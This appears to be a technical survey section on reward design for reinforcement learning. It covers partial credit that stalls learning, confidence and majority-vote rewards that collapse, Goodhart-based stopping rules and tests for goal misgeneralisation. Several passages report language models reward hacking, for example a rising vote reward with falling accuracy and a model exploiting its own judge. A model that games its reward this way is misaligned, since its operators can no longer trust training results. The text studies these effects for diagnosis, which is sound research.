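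### Choosing a method and monitoring the run

Rescaling the true reward is worth trying first, because it is simple and was enough in James Bond. If it isn't enough, which method to try next depends mainly on how often a competent agent receives the true reward.

If a competent agent gets the true reward often, annealing is a good default. The schedule should end well before training does, and it should depend on the agent's success if the task gets harder along the way. If the true reward stays rare even for a competent agent, it is safer to reduce the added reward's weight to a small value below the calculated threshold than to zero. A correction such as ADOPS is another option.

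EIPO makes sense for varied tasks when tuning a schedule for each is impractical. Retraining suits robots and other settings where gathering experience is harder than doing more computation, especially if the bonus is still high at the end. Forbes and colleagues did not test EIPO or OOO alongside ADOPS, so we cannot tell from their results which would work best in Montezuma's Revenge.

With any of these methods, it helps to plot the true return, the proxy measure, the average bonus and the bonus weight over the same training time. With OOO, the relevant true return is the retrained policy's, because the exploring policy may score badly while collecting useful data.

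| Pattern | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| True return is still zero when the weight is almost gone | The weight fell before the agent found the true reward | Slow the schedule or tie it to success |
| True return levels off while the weighted bonus stays high | The bonus still competes with the task | Lower the weight or retrain without the bonus |
| Proxy measure stays high after the weight reaches zero | Old bonuses remain in the value estimates, or the proxy behaviour also serves the task | Train longer without the bonus and compare with a retrained policy |
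| True return dips after the weight falls, then recovers | The agent is adjusting to the new objective | Continue |
| True return drops as the weight nears zero and stays low | Removing the bonus has undone learning | Return to an earlier copy and keep a small weight |

A lasting drop in performance is easier to diagnose if the designer saves a copy of the agent before reducing the bonus's weight. The designer can then continue training from that copy twice, once with the weight held constant and once with the weight reduced on schedule. If only the agent trained on the schedule gets worse, the cause is probably the loss of the bonus rather than unstable training.

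It also helps to record how often each agent reaches intermediate points, such as the first key or the second room. If an agent used to reach the first key in most episodes and now rarely does, it has lost an early part of the route, even if its average score has fallen only slightly. If it still reaches the key but no longer gets through the next door, it has lost a later part. The designer could then restore the bonus for only that part of the route.

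## Partial credit that delays the true objective

A language model that has to follow two instructions at once will often follow only one. The designer can give it half the reward for that, or none. With half the reward, training can settle on following one instruction and stay there for a long time, even though following both earns the most. Comparing the values of the two behaviours, as in the loop examples, would not reveal this problem, because it comes from the learning process rather than the objective.

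### Why a common output outpaces a better one

In the single-choice setting of Shang and colleagues, each output y has a score s(y) that determines its probability:

π(y) = exp(s(y)) / Σ_z exp(s(z))

In the simplest version, policy gradient changes each score at the rate

ds(y)/dt = π(y) · (r(y) − V)

where r(y) is the output's reward, V is the average reward under the current policy, and r(y) − V is the output's advantage.

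Suppose three outputs have rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1 and starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.49. The average reward is 0.01 + 0.4 − 0.49 = −0.08.

| Output | Reward | Probability | Advantage | Growth of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.01 | 1.08 | 0.011 |
| Mediocre | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Bad | −1 | 0.49 | −0.92 | −0.45 |

The best output has the largest advantage, but the mediocre output's score grows about 41 times as fast. Since the probabilities have to add up to 1, the best output soon becomes less likely even though its score is rising.

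If we run the rule forward in small steps, the best output's probability falls from 1% to about 0.03%, while the mediocre output's rises to nearly 100%. The average reward is then almost 0.8. The best output's advantage has shrunk to 0.2, and its score grows at about 0.00006, roughly 180 times slower than at the start. The best output eventually overtakes the mediocre one, but it takes roughly 500 times as long to reach a probability of one half as it would if the mediocre output were also worth −1.

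### How long the delay can be

Mei and colleagues identified this pull in 2020 as a "gravity well", according to *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022). They showed that policies that already strongly favour a mediocre output are slow to escape it, but they did not establish how far training itself drives a policy into that position.

Shang and colleagues prove that the delay has no upper limit. They compare training on the true reward with training on a proxy that differs only in giving the mediocre output the lowest reward. For any length of time T, training on the true reward takes at least T longer to produce a nearly optimal policy if the best output is rare enough at the start.

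The proof follows the same steps as the example. While the mediocre output is far more common, its score grows faster and the best output's probability falls. Let p be the best output's starting probability. The decline continues at least until all outputs other than the mediocre one have a combined probability of order p^(14/13), which is smaller than p. Updates shrink as a policy approaches certainty, so escaping the mediocre output takes time of at least order p^(−14/13). With the altered reward, the mediocre output never gains an advantage, and the policy reaches the best output in time of at most order 1/p. The gap between the two times grows without limit as p approaches zero.

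The guaranteed ratio grows much more slowly than the gap. It rises as p^(−1/13), so making the best output a million times rarer only about triples the ratio. The example suggests that real delays can be far longer than guaranteed.

The theorem assumes one input, exact gradients, infinitely small steps and a linear softmax policy, which computes each score as a weighted sum of fixed features. Its starting conditions are also demanding. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the bad outputs must start with a combined probability of 4% to 8% and the best output with less than about one in a million, leaving the mediocre output with over 90%.

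The stall also occurs well outside those conditions. In simulations with five outputs, Shang and colleagues gave the mediocre output a starting probability of 50% and the best output 5%, 10% or 15%. Training stalled at the mediocre output, and the stall lasted longer when the best output was rarer. Lowering the mediocre output's reward to −1 removed the stall. The pattern was similar when they estimated gradients from samples.

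A designer could not have predicted this delay from the initial reward variance, although earlier work had linked low variance to slow training. In the three-output example, the initial variance is about 0.81 under the true reward and 0.04 under the altered reward, yet training is much faster with the altered reward. The variance under the true reward collapses later, once nearly every output is the mediocre one.

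### When a partial solution resembles the full one

So far, raising one output's score has left the others alone. In a language model, an update that makes one answer more likely also affects similar answers. The full rule adds up these effects:

ds(y)/dt = Σ_z π(z) · (r(z) − V) · ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩

Here φ(y) is the list of features of output y. The inner product ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩ is positive when outputs z and y have similar features and negative when they have opposing ones.

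A program that fails only on empty input and one that prints a fixed answer may both pass half the tests. Learning to write the nearly correct program plausibly makes a correct one more likely, but learning to print a fixed answer probably doesn't.

Shang and colleagues prove that the delay is longer when the mediocre and best outputs have opposing features. For some starting policies, the average reward never rises above the mediocre output's reward, even though the policy could represent choosing the best output with near certainty. Sufficiently similar features remove the stall, because progress on the mediocre output also makes the best one more likely. But if the features are very similar, a low reward for the mediocre output keeps the best output from ever becoming more likely than the mediocre one.

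Nobody can identify these features in a large network in advance, but a designer can train briefly on partial credit and check whether full successes become more common along with partial ones.

### Half the reward for one instruction

Shang and colleagues tested partial credit on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. They added the same two instructions to each of 4,000 ordinary prompts. In one experiment, the instructions were to start the answer with a verb and to begin each word with the next letter of the alphabet. One reward design gave 0.5 for each instruction followed. The other, a binary reward, gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

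The model learned through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. In its usual form, GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one of 96 answers follows both instructions, 60 follow only the easy one and 35 follow neither. With partial credit, the complete answer gets an advantage of 2.7 and each of the 60 half-right answers gets 0.7, for a total of 42. With the binary reward, the complete answer gets 9.7 and every other answer gets −0.1.

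Partial credit therefore directs most early learning at the easy instruction. If the model later follows that instruction every time, a single complete answer in the group again gets 9.7. But by then, complete answers may be too rare to appear in the sample.

When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could leave it following only the easier one, while the binary reward could teach it both. When the starting rates were similar, both rewards tended to work. Two other small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, showed the same pattern.

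In the Qwen experiment, however, the model trained with the binary reward learned both instructions in only about half the runs and neither in the others. Results differed even between runs with the same random seed, because of small variations in GPU arithmetic. Someone who can do only one run might reasonably prefer a design that reliably teaches one instruction.

Unequal starting rates did not always cause a stall either. Under partial credit, Qwen quickly learned both instructions in some other pairs. The binary reward also worked for one of these pairs but failed for another. It tended to fail when the model almost never followed both instructions at the start. Starting rates are a warning sign, but they aren't enough to decide which reward to use.

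### A safe square in a maze

An independent experiment shows that the workable range of partial credit can be narrow. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on mazes with a goal worth 1 and a safe square that was much easier to reach. Hitting a wall or running out of time earned 0. Every maze had a solution, so heading for the safe square was never the best possible policy.

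When the safe square was worth 0.4, agents trained with GRPO or a similar method, RLOO, soon learned to always go there and never try for the goal. RLOO agents did the same at every tested value of 0.3 or more. At 0.2 they still sometimes reached the goal but soon stopped improving, and at 0.1 they nearly stopped using the safe square.

An agent that reaches the goal in 20% of its attempts earns 0.2 per attempt on average, so a safe square worth 0.4 is the better choice for now. But an agent that stops attempting the goal stops getting better at reaching it. Arora and colleagues found that RLOO could learn a useful policy when the safe square was worth less than the agent's current success rate. Rewarding random behaviour, a common remedy for settling on one behaviour too early, did not help.

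Their own method, GracefulRL, maximises a different quantity:

(1 − c) · log P(success) + c · log(1 − P(error))

where c, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the agent should avoid errors. The logarithm divides the update toward success by the probability of success, which compensates for its rarity. In the maze, GracefulRL reached higher success rates with fewer errors than RLOO with a safe reward tied to the current success rate. It still has to sample some successes, since a group without any gives no push toward the goal.

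Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, instead change the update to give more weight to outputs that are both better than average and surprising. They prove that this method quickly escapes mediocre outputs in a simple single-choice setting. GracefulRL did better than this method in Arora and colleagues' maze comparison.

### Which reward errors do harm

Shang and colleagues treat any difference between the proxy reward and the true reward as an error, and classify errors by their effect on learning. If only complete answers have true value, partial credit is itself an error. Their categories can serve as a checklist for it:

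| Difference from the true reward | Effect | Check for partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| A poor output earns more than the best one | Harmful: can cause reward hacking | Can an incomplete answer outscore a complete one? |
| A poor output earns a middling reward, above the average, and starts out likelier than the best | Harmful: can stall learning | Are partial answers much more common than complete ones? |
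| A poor output earns the wrong reward, but less than the starting average | Usually benign | Is the credit small enough to stay below the average? |
| An output that is very unlikely at the start earns the wrong reward | Benign for a limited time | Could a rare exploit become common in a long run? |
| A mediocre output earns less than it deserves and starts out likelier than the best | Can be beneficial | Would withholding credit steer the model past a common half-solution? |

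The test against the average takes only a few samples from the untrained model. If a share h of its answers earns partial credit c, a share f is fully correct and the rest earn 0, the average reward is hc + f. The credit stays below that average only if

c < f / (1 − h)

When 60% of answers are partial and 1% are complete, the limit is 0.025, and a credit of 0.5 is twenty times that. In the maze, f/(1 − h) is the success rate among attempts that don't end at the safe square, which fits the limit that Arora and colleagues observed. Partial answers start with a positive advantage if the credit exceeds the limit, but training doesn't always stall, as the exceptions with Qwen show.

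An output's low starting probability is less reassuring than the table suggests, because a rare exploit that earns the highest proxy reward can still take over eventually. The proof covers a fixed amount of training, and the starting probability it allows shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 for each added unit of training time (for features of length 1).

Shang and colleagues also tested whether the classification predicts training results. They trained four language models with 13 learned reward models each and compared how well different measures of reward model accuracy predicted the improvement. Predictions were usually better when the measure ignored ranking errors in which the wrongly favoured answers scored below the average. Giving less weight to errors on unlikely answers did not consistently help. Even the improved measure had a correlation below 0.4 with the results, so the checklist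 is more useful for finding possible problems than for predicting how a run will end.

### When partial credit is the only signal

Withholding partial credit works only if the model sometimes succeeds completely. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programs for a puzzle game in a language they had invented. On the chosen family of puzzles, the model failed every problem in 128 attempts, so a reward for passing all the tests gave it nothing to learn from.

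When Sun and colleagues rewarded a model for the share of tests its programs passed, it began to learn, but progress stopped after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. At 768 programs per step, that is less than one complete success every 13 steps. Training worked when they used this partial credit as a warm-up and then switched to a binary reward for passing every test. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

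The warm-up failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the share of tests passed rose slightly and then levelled off without any complete successes. For the original family, practice on related puzzles could replace the warm-up, but only if those puzzles required similar reasoning. Puzzles about matching colour patterns helped, while puzzles of similar difficulty about reading colours as numbers did not.

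On ordinary programming problems, which the models could often solve already, partial credit brought no lasting benefit. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared partial credit with a binary reward in four combinations of model and algorithm. In their main setting, partial credit sped up early learning, but the final success rates were almost equal (40.9% against 40.6% for the binary reward). With Qwen3-4B, partial credit ended lower, at 44.2% against 46.4%. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts would succeed was about two points lower with partial credit in all four comparisons. Switching from partial credit to the binary reward a third of the way through training only matched the results of using the binary reward throughout.

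Li and colleagues argue that this happens because the share of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to correct. A crude shortcut can pass most tests, while a sound program with one small mistake can fail most of them. When no program in a group is fully correct, the updates from partly correct ones tend to point in different directions and cancel out.

Better partial credit can solve some of these problems. The method in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) rewards a solution for each intermediate point it reaches, and gives credit for all of them once it reaches the goal. The best policies are the same as under a reward for the final result alone, so a model cannot gain by collecting points instead of finishing. The model could still stall on the way, because the true reward alone causes the stall in the three-output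 example.

A binary reward can be enough even when complete successes are quite rare. In *Agnostics* (2025), Qwen 3 4B learned to write Fortran, although before training it solved only 0.09% of the training problems it attempted, or about one in 1,100. During training the rate averaged 6.64%. A designer whose batches already contain a few complete successes can start with the binary reward and add partial credit later if needed.

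## Language models rewarded for their own confidence

Partial credit and binary rewards both require an answer key. Without one, a designer can reward a language model for its own confidence. This intrinsic reward is then the whole objective, so changing its weight cannot let the true reward overtake it. Training on confidence can still raise accuracy for a while.

### Five formulas for confidence

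He et al. compared five of these rewards. In the table, a response y has T tokens, πₜ is the model's probability distribution for token t, and πₜ(yₜ) is the probability of the token it chose. H is entropy, and U is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

| Reward | Formula | Highest for |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most common among N samples, otherwise 0 | Agreement with the other samples |
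| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σₜ KL(U‖πₜ) | Distributions far from uniform |
| Token-level entropy | −(1/T) Σₜ H(πₜ) | Low average uncertainty |
| Trajectory-level entropy | (1/T) Σₜ log πₜ(yₜ) | Tokens the model considers likely |
| Probability | π₁(y₁) × π₂(y₂) × … × π_T(y_T) | Likely responses, especially short ones |

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens, and the probability of the most likely one rises from 0.7 to 0.97 while the other three remain equally likely. Self-certainty then rises from 0.43 to 2.08 and the token-level entropy reward from −0.94 to −0.17, regardless of which token is most likely. Majority voting compares only final answers, not token probabilities, so it suits tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check whether two answers match.

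### From 40% to 93% in three rounds

He and colleagues derive what majority voting does to a single question. In each round, training maximises the vote reward minus β times the KL divergence from the current policy, a penalty that discourages large changes. The best policy for that round multiplies the probability of every response by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The reward r is 1 for responses with the majority answer and 0 for the rest. If the majority answer has probability p before the round, its new probability is

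p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β). With β = 1 the factor is 2.72, so applying it repeatedly raises the probability of a majority answer from 0.40 to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93.

The formula does not depend on whether the majority answer is right. If it is right, accuracy on this question rises from 40% to 93%. If it is wrong and the right answer starts with a probability of 30%, accuracy falls to about 3%.

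Repeating the round drives p to 1, and the remaining gap is eventually multiplied by e^(−1/β) each round, which is 0.37 here. In the limit, the model always gives its initial majority answer, and the different ways of reaching that answer keep the relative probabilities they had before training. Researchers call this sharpening. Real training takes one gradient step per round and covers only part of the distance, so it is slower, but it reaches the same limit as long as every step makes some minimum progress.

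The theorem assumes that the majority answer stays the same throughout. He et al. checked this assumption on four mathematics problems with 1,024 samples per step. Each problem's leading answer started with 7% to 15% of the samples, kept its lead, and reached 98.5% to 99.8% after 50 steps.

The assumption is less safe with the eight samples per question used in ordinary training. If the leading answer has probability 0.40, the runner-up has 0.35 and many rare answers share the rest, the runner-up gets more votes than the leader in 36% of groups. A few such groups early in training could make the runner-up the more probable answer, and further training would then concentrate probability on it.

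The derivation also resets the penalty's reference to the current policy in every round. If the reference were always the original model, the majority answer's probability would stop rising at 0.64 in this example. That limit rises quickly as β falls, and would be 0.9999 at β = 0.1.

### Early gains and three kinds of collapse

For their main comparison, He and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. One copy was rewarded for answers that matched the majority vote, and the other for answers that matched the answer key. The test problems came from three American mathematics competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023), with 32 solutions per problem. Early in training, the majority-vote copy matched or beat the other on all three. It then began reward hacking, and its vote reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

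Tuning delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. The researchers varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of samples for each of the five rewards, and performance eventually declined under nearly every setting. When they combined the most stable choices, the model still collapsed at about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

The five rewards failed in three ways:

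- Majority voting and self-certainty declined gradually and lasted longest.
- The probability reward made responses too short. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.35, while a hundred such tokens have 0.00003, so cutting the reasoning raises the reward.
- The two entropy rewards led to repetition. They average over tokens, so a model can improve its score by padding a response with text it finds easy to predict. If 20 tokens average an entropy of 0.5, adding 80 repeated tokens at 0.01 lowers the average to about 0.11.

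Dividing by length would probably fix the second problem, but it is also what makes padding profitable in the third.

He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using the trajectory-level entropy reward. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right in two runs and from right to wrong in one. In the other 22, the model became more confident in its initial answer. The two improvements are compatible with sharpening, because the sample with the highest reward was usually correct in those runs even though the model's most likely answer was wrong at first.

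### Wrong votes that cancel out

Sharpening can account for the early gains. Suppose that on 60 out of 100 questions, the right answer is the model's most likely answer, with probability 40%. On the other 40, a wrong answer is most likely and the right one has probability 20%. Average accuracy starts at 32%. Complete sharpening raises it to 60%, because the model then always gives its most likely answer, which is right on 60 of the questions.

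But training on one question also changes the model's answers to others, because all questions share the model's parameters. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) measured this effect in Qwen3-4B-Base with 256 questions per update. A question's own contribution to the update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In the first batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, and the update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

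Wrong votes do little damage as long as they push the model in unrelated directions. Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting the answer key for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and measuring the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one. The cosine is 1 when the two updates point the same way. The estimated cosine was still 1 when they flipped 20% of the rewards at random, but it fell to 0.29 when they flipped the same share by a rule based on response length. The majority-vote update had a cosine of about 1 on all five models they tested. Self-certainty had a lower cosine, 0.90 on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, because it favours the same kind of response on every question.

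Training with an answer key still improved the model more than training with votes. After 20 steps, single-sample accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, had risen by 23.7 percentage points with votes and 26.2 with the key. The accuracy of the majority answer among 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with the key. Voting thus produced most of the gain in how consistently the model answered correctly, but only about a quarter of the gain in majority-answer accuracy, much as sharpening predicts. These were short runs on one model, so they show the initial improvement but not the later decline.

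### Why a small dataset can avoid collapse

In the example with 100 questions, sharpening alone would take accuracy to 60% and leave it there, so it cannot explain why a model's accuracy would fall to nearly zero. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, traces the fall to a bias that all questions share, such as a preference for one answer.

In the simplest version, each of N questions has two possible answers, and zᵢ is the log-odds of the first answer to question i. It changes at the rate

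dzᵢ/dt = (η/N)·F(zᵢ) + ηλ²·(average of F over all questions)

where η is the learning rate, F is the push toward a question's current majority answer and λ is the strength of the shared bias. The first term sharpens each question separately. It shrinks as N grows, because each question then receives a smaller share of the training. The second term moves every question toward the same answer, and N does not slow it down.

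If half the questions lean each way, the average push starts at zero, but chance imbalances in the samples move it away from zero. With three votes per question, the shared bias grows while the questions' leading answers are below about 79%, and training on the questions counteracts it above that level. A small dataset therefore passes that level quickly, while a large one gives the bias time to grow until every question has the same answer. In simulations with λ = 0.1 and leading answers that started at 62%, the threshold dataset size was about 536 questions. Doubling λ cuts this threshold by a factor of more than four.

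The pattern matches an experiment in which He and colleagues trained every run for 600 steps of 32 questions, so a model trained on 32 problems saw each one 600 times, and a model trained on 16,384 saw each about once. Training on 32 or 128 problems was stable, while sets of 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking. The model trained on 32 problems also stayed closer to the original, with a KL divergence of 0.057, about half that of the model trained on 512. The researchers therefore suggest that small sets cause local overfitting but leave the model's general behaviour mostly unchanged.

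Training on a small dataset can stay stable even when the model's majority votes are wrong. In another run, the researchers picked 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the votes was right, yet the model did not collapse and its scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 improved. Majority voting is therefore a reasonable way to adapt a model to a small set of test questions. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 raised accuracy on both competitions, with no later decline.

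Ding tested the theory on a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, but not on a pretrained language model. The Transformer compared the sums of two groups of digits. It never collapsed when its design ruled out a shared bias, and collapse returned when Ding restored the bias, which is good evidence for the mechanism. Predicting collapse was harder. One network had almost no undecided questions at the start, and under the theory it had no risk of collapse, but it collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

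### Models that last longer

Models vary widely in how long they take to collapse. He et al. define the Model Collapse Step as the step at which the accuracy of the vote rewards falls below 1%, and propose it as a quick test of whether a model is worth training with an answer key. Across seven models from three families, those that collapsed later also gained more on AIME 2024 from ordinary training with an answer key. Testing all seven took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for the full training runs.

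Much of the correlation may come from the gap between three weak models, which collapsed at steps 14, 19 and 22, and four strong ones, which collapsed at steps 112, 128, 172 and 195. The researchers say the test needs no correct answers, but they calculate the accuracy of the rewards by comparing them with the answer key, so the test saves computation but not labels.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) also found large differences between models. They trained Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 problems at a time. With majority voting as the reward, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra pretraining on mathematics, stayed stable on mathematics problems. Even that model collapsed after about 200 steps when the reward was self-certainty.

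One collapsed model shows the shared bias in an extreme form. Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science questions with majority voting, improved at first and collapsed after 500 steps. By step 846 it was answering 0 to unrelated questions. On one about a sugar solution, its reasoning reached the correct 68.4 grams, and on one about a wheel, it derived the correct formula for the top speed, but its final answer to both was 0. All its samples agreed, so it received the full reward.

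The standard runs by Rahman and colleagues lasted 496 updates, about half as long as the most stable run by He and colleagues, so the stable model does not refute the claim that collapse is inevitable. But it trained on 1,024 problems, well above the number at which Qwen3-1.7B-Base had failed, which shows that dataset size alone does not determine whether a model collapses.

Training before reinforcement learning can also affect whether majority voting helps. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics under majority voting. Rahman and colleagues then trained the base version of that model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and fine-tuned it on 43,500 problems with worked reasoning. This version improved substantially under majority voting. Fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions did not help, even after the extra pretraining. The researchers attribute the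 difference to reasoning that supports the final answer. This is plausible, since the model's samples can then agree because their reasoning leads to the same answer, rather than only because the model tends to give that answer.

### Rewards that preserve rare answers

A designer can counter collapse by adding a second intrinsic reward, for answers that few of the samples give. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how strong it has to be. Suppose the bonus for an answer that n out of G samples give is c·log(G/n). Near collapse, G − 1 samples agree and one differs. The majority samples earn 1 + c·log(G/(G − 1)) each, and the odd one out earns c·log G. The odd one earns more if

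c > 1/log(G − 1)

With 16 samples, the threshold weight for the bonus is 0.37. Below it, the rare answer still becomes less likely, however long training lasts. This value applies if the designer adds the bonus before GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation. Adding it afterwards requires a weight two to three times as large, because the division magnifies the vote reward when nearly all samples agree. Raising the sampling temperature, a common remedy, changes how fast the model collapses but not whether it does.

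Hwang and Hwang added the bonus when training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 with majority voting. It prevented collapse and raised the chance that at least one of 32 samples would be right, but lowered the accuracy of a single sample. This trade-off follows from their theory, in which a bonus that treats all answers alike keeps them in the same order of probability. It can therefore preserve a correct minority answer but cannot turn it into the majority.

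The bonus is therefore useful mainly to someone who has another way to choose among the samples. The bonus also has to preserve the right kind of variety. Ding rewarded the small Transformer for keeping its answers evenly balanced across questions. The network no longer gave the same answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance because it settled on a different pattern unrelated to the task.

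### Bringing in evidence of correctness

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) warns that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence. A designer who can check some answers could use verified rewards for those and votes for the rest.

One experiment by Rahman and colleagues resembles this mixture. They trained models with an answer key but replaced some of the correct answers with each model's most common wrong answer. Most models did nearly as well with up to 30% of the answers replaced as with the full key. Qwen models tolerated 70% on mathematics and science, while Llama models got worse at 50%. The experiment fixed the wrong answers in advance, whereas real votes change with the model and can drift toward a shared answer.

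If the designer can check every answer, the reward again combines confidence with correctness. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and agreement with the majority earns λ. A wrong majority answer then earns λ and a correct minority answer earns 1, so correct answers earn more whenever λ is below 1. Training could still get stuck on the wrong majority answer if λ is high.

He et al. rewarded models according to their own judgements of their solutions to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Solutions to Countdown are easier to check than to find, and this reward worked much better than the trajectory-level entropy reward. The judgements became less accurate around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own judge, but their accuracy then recovered while the true success rate kept rising. The success rate of an instruction-trained Qwen3-1.7B rose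 from just over 60% to more than 80%. The base version improved with only one of two judging prompts, so the method depends on a competent judge as well as an easily checked task.

### When to stop without measuring the true reward

Voting often helps before it harms, so stopping training at the right time would keep the gain. Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) explain the law geometrically and use that explanation to derive a stopping rule.

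A policy's occupancy measure η lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by its reward, so a reward function defines a direction in which the return rises fastest. The occupancy measures that policies can achieve form a solid with flat faces. Training on a proxy moves the occupancy measure through this solid in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true return if the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction are less than 90° apart. When the occupancy measure reaches a face, it has to move along that face, and the new direction may lower the true return.

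In a two-dimensional version, the proxy reward points east and the true reward points 60° north of east, both with length 1. Training on the proxy first moves east, and each unit of movement adds 1 to the proxy return and 0.5 to the true return. A wall running 40° south of east then blocks further movement east. Each unit of movement along the wall in that direction still adds 0.77 to the proxy return but subtracts 0.17 from the true return.

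The rule is to stop at the first policy for which the next step satisfies

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved in η) < sin(θ)·‖R₁‖

where ‖R₁‖ is the length of the proxy reward, counting only the part that can affect the ranking of policies, and θ is the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward. With θ = 60° the threshold is 0.87. Sliding along the wall gains only 0.77, so training should stop when it gets there.

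The designer must know θ in advance. If the true angle is larger than the assumed bound, the guarantee no longer holds. If the bound is too cautious, training stops earlier than it has to. Even a correct bound can forfeit some true reward, because the rule has to be safe for every possible true reward within that angle. If the true reward had pointed 60° south of east, sliding along the wall would have added 0.94 per unit, but the rule would have prevented that gain.

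Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small grid worlds and randomly generated environments. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

The theorem does not transfer directly to a model trained on its own votes. Its proof assumes a fixed proxy reward, but the vote reward for an answer changes as the model changes, so no single angle describes the whole run. A language model also has too many possible texts for anyone to list its occupancy measure, although sampling could approximate it. A rough equivalent would be to stop when the vote reward rises only slightly for each further increase in KL divergence from the original model, but the theorem gives no threshold for this rule.

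Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements if these are available at some cost. For a language model, it is simpler to use those judgements to measure accuracy directly on a held-out sample. With 200 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a collapse but not a slight decline. The designer can save a copy of the model at regular intervals and keep the one with the highest accuracy.

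When no correct answers are available, the safest plan is to train on a small set of questions and set a limit on training steps beforehand. Running the same reward on a similar task that has an answer key can help to set the limit, because it shows roughly when accuracy starts to fall. Shrinking responses, repeated text and the same final answer to unrelated questions are reasons to stop before the limit. Training should still stop at the limit if none of these signs appear, because the small Transformer's answers stayed varied while its accuracy fell to chance.

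## Testing whether a trained agent still pursues the proxy

An agent that earns a high true return at the end of training may be pursuing the true goal or a proxy that has so far led to the same behavior. A designer can test this by putting the agent in situations where the goal and the proxy call for different behavior, comparing it with an agent trained without the added reward, and then training it further.

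### Why a high training reward settles nothing

In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained PPO agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

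Training reward could not have revealed this, however many training levels were used, because "go to the coin" and "go right" require the same moves and earn the same reward on those levels. The researchers call the result goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. This agent was trained on the true reward alone. An added reward gives an agent a further reason to learn a proxy, because it rewards the proxy directly.

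Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. A little contrary evidence is not always enough. In a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the top right corner. The agents kept using the corner as a proxy until that region was quite large, probably because the corner was still close to the cheese.

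### A procedure in four steps

1. Remove the added reward and freeze the agent. Record its true return and its proxy measure on the ordinary task. A frozen agent does not learn from rewards, so this step only provides a baseline.
2. Build situations in which the proxy and the true goal lead different ways, and count how often the agent chooses each.
3. Run the same situations with agents trained on the true reward alone.
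4. Continue training a copy of the agent on the true reward alone, in an environment that still offers the proxy, and repeat the measurement at intervals.

For an agent trained with a novelty bonus, the test could be a fork with the goal in view on one side and an unexplored passage on the other. Swapping the sides in half the episodes rules out a habit of turning left. Changing the length of the unexplored passage shows how much true reward the agent will give up. At a discount factor of 0.99, a detour of 2 steps reduces the goal's discounted value by 2%, and a detour of 20 steps reduces it by 18%. An agent that takes only the short detour has a much weaker preference for novelty than one that takes both.

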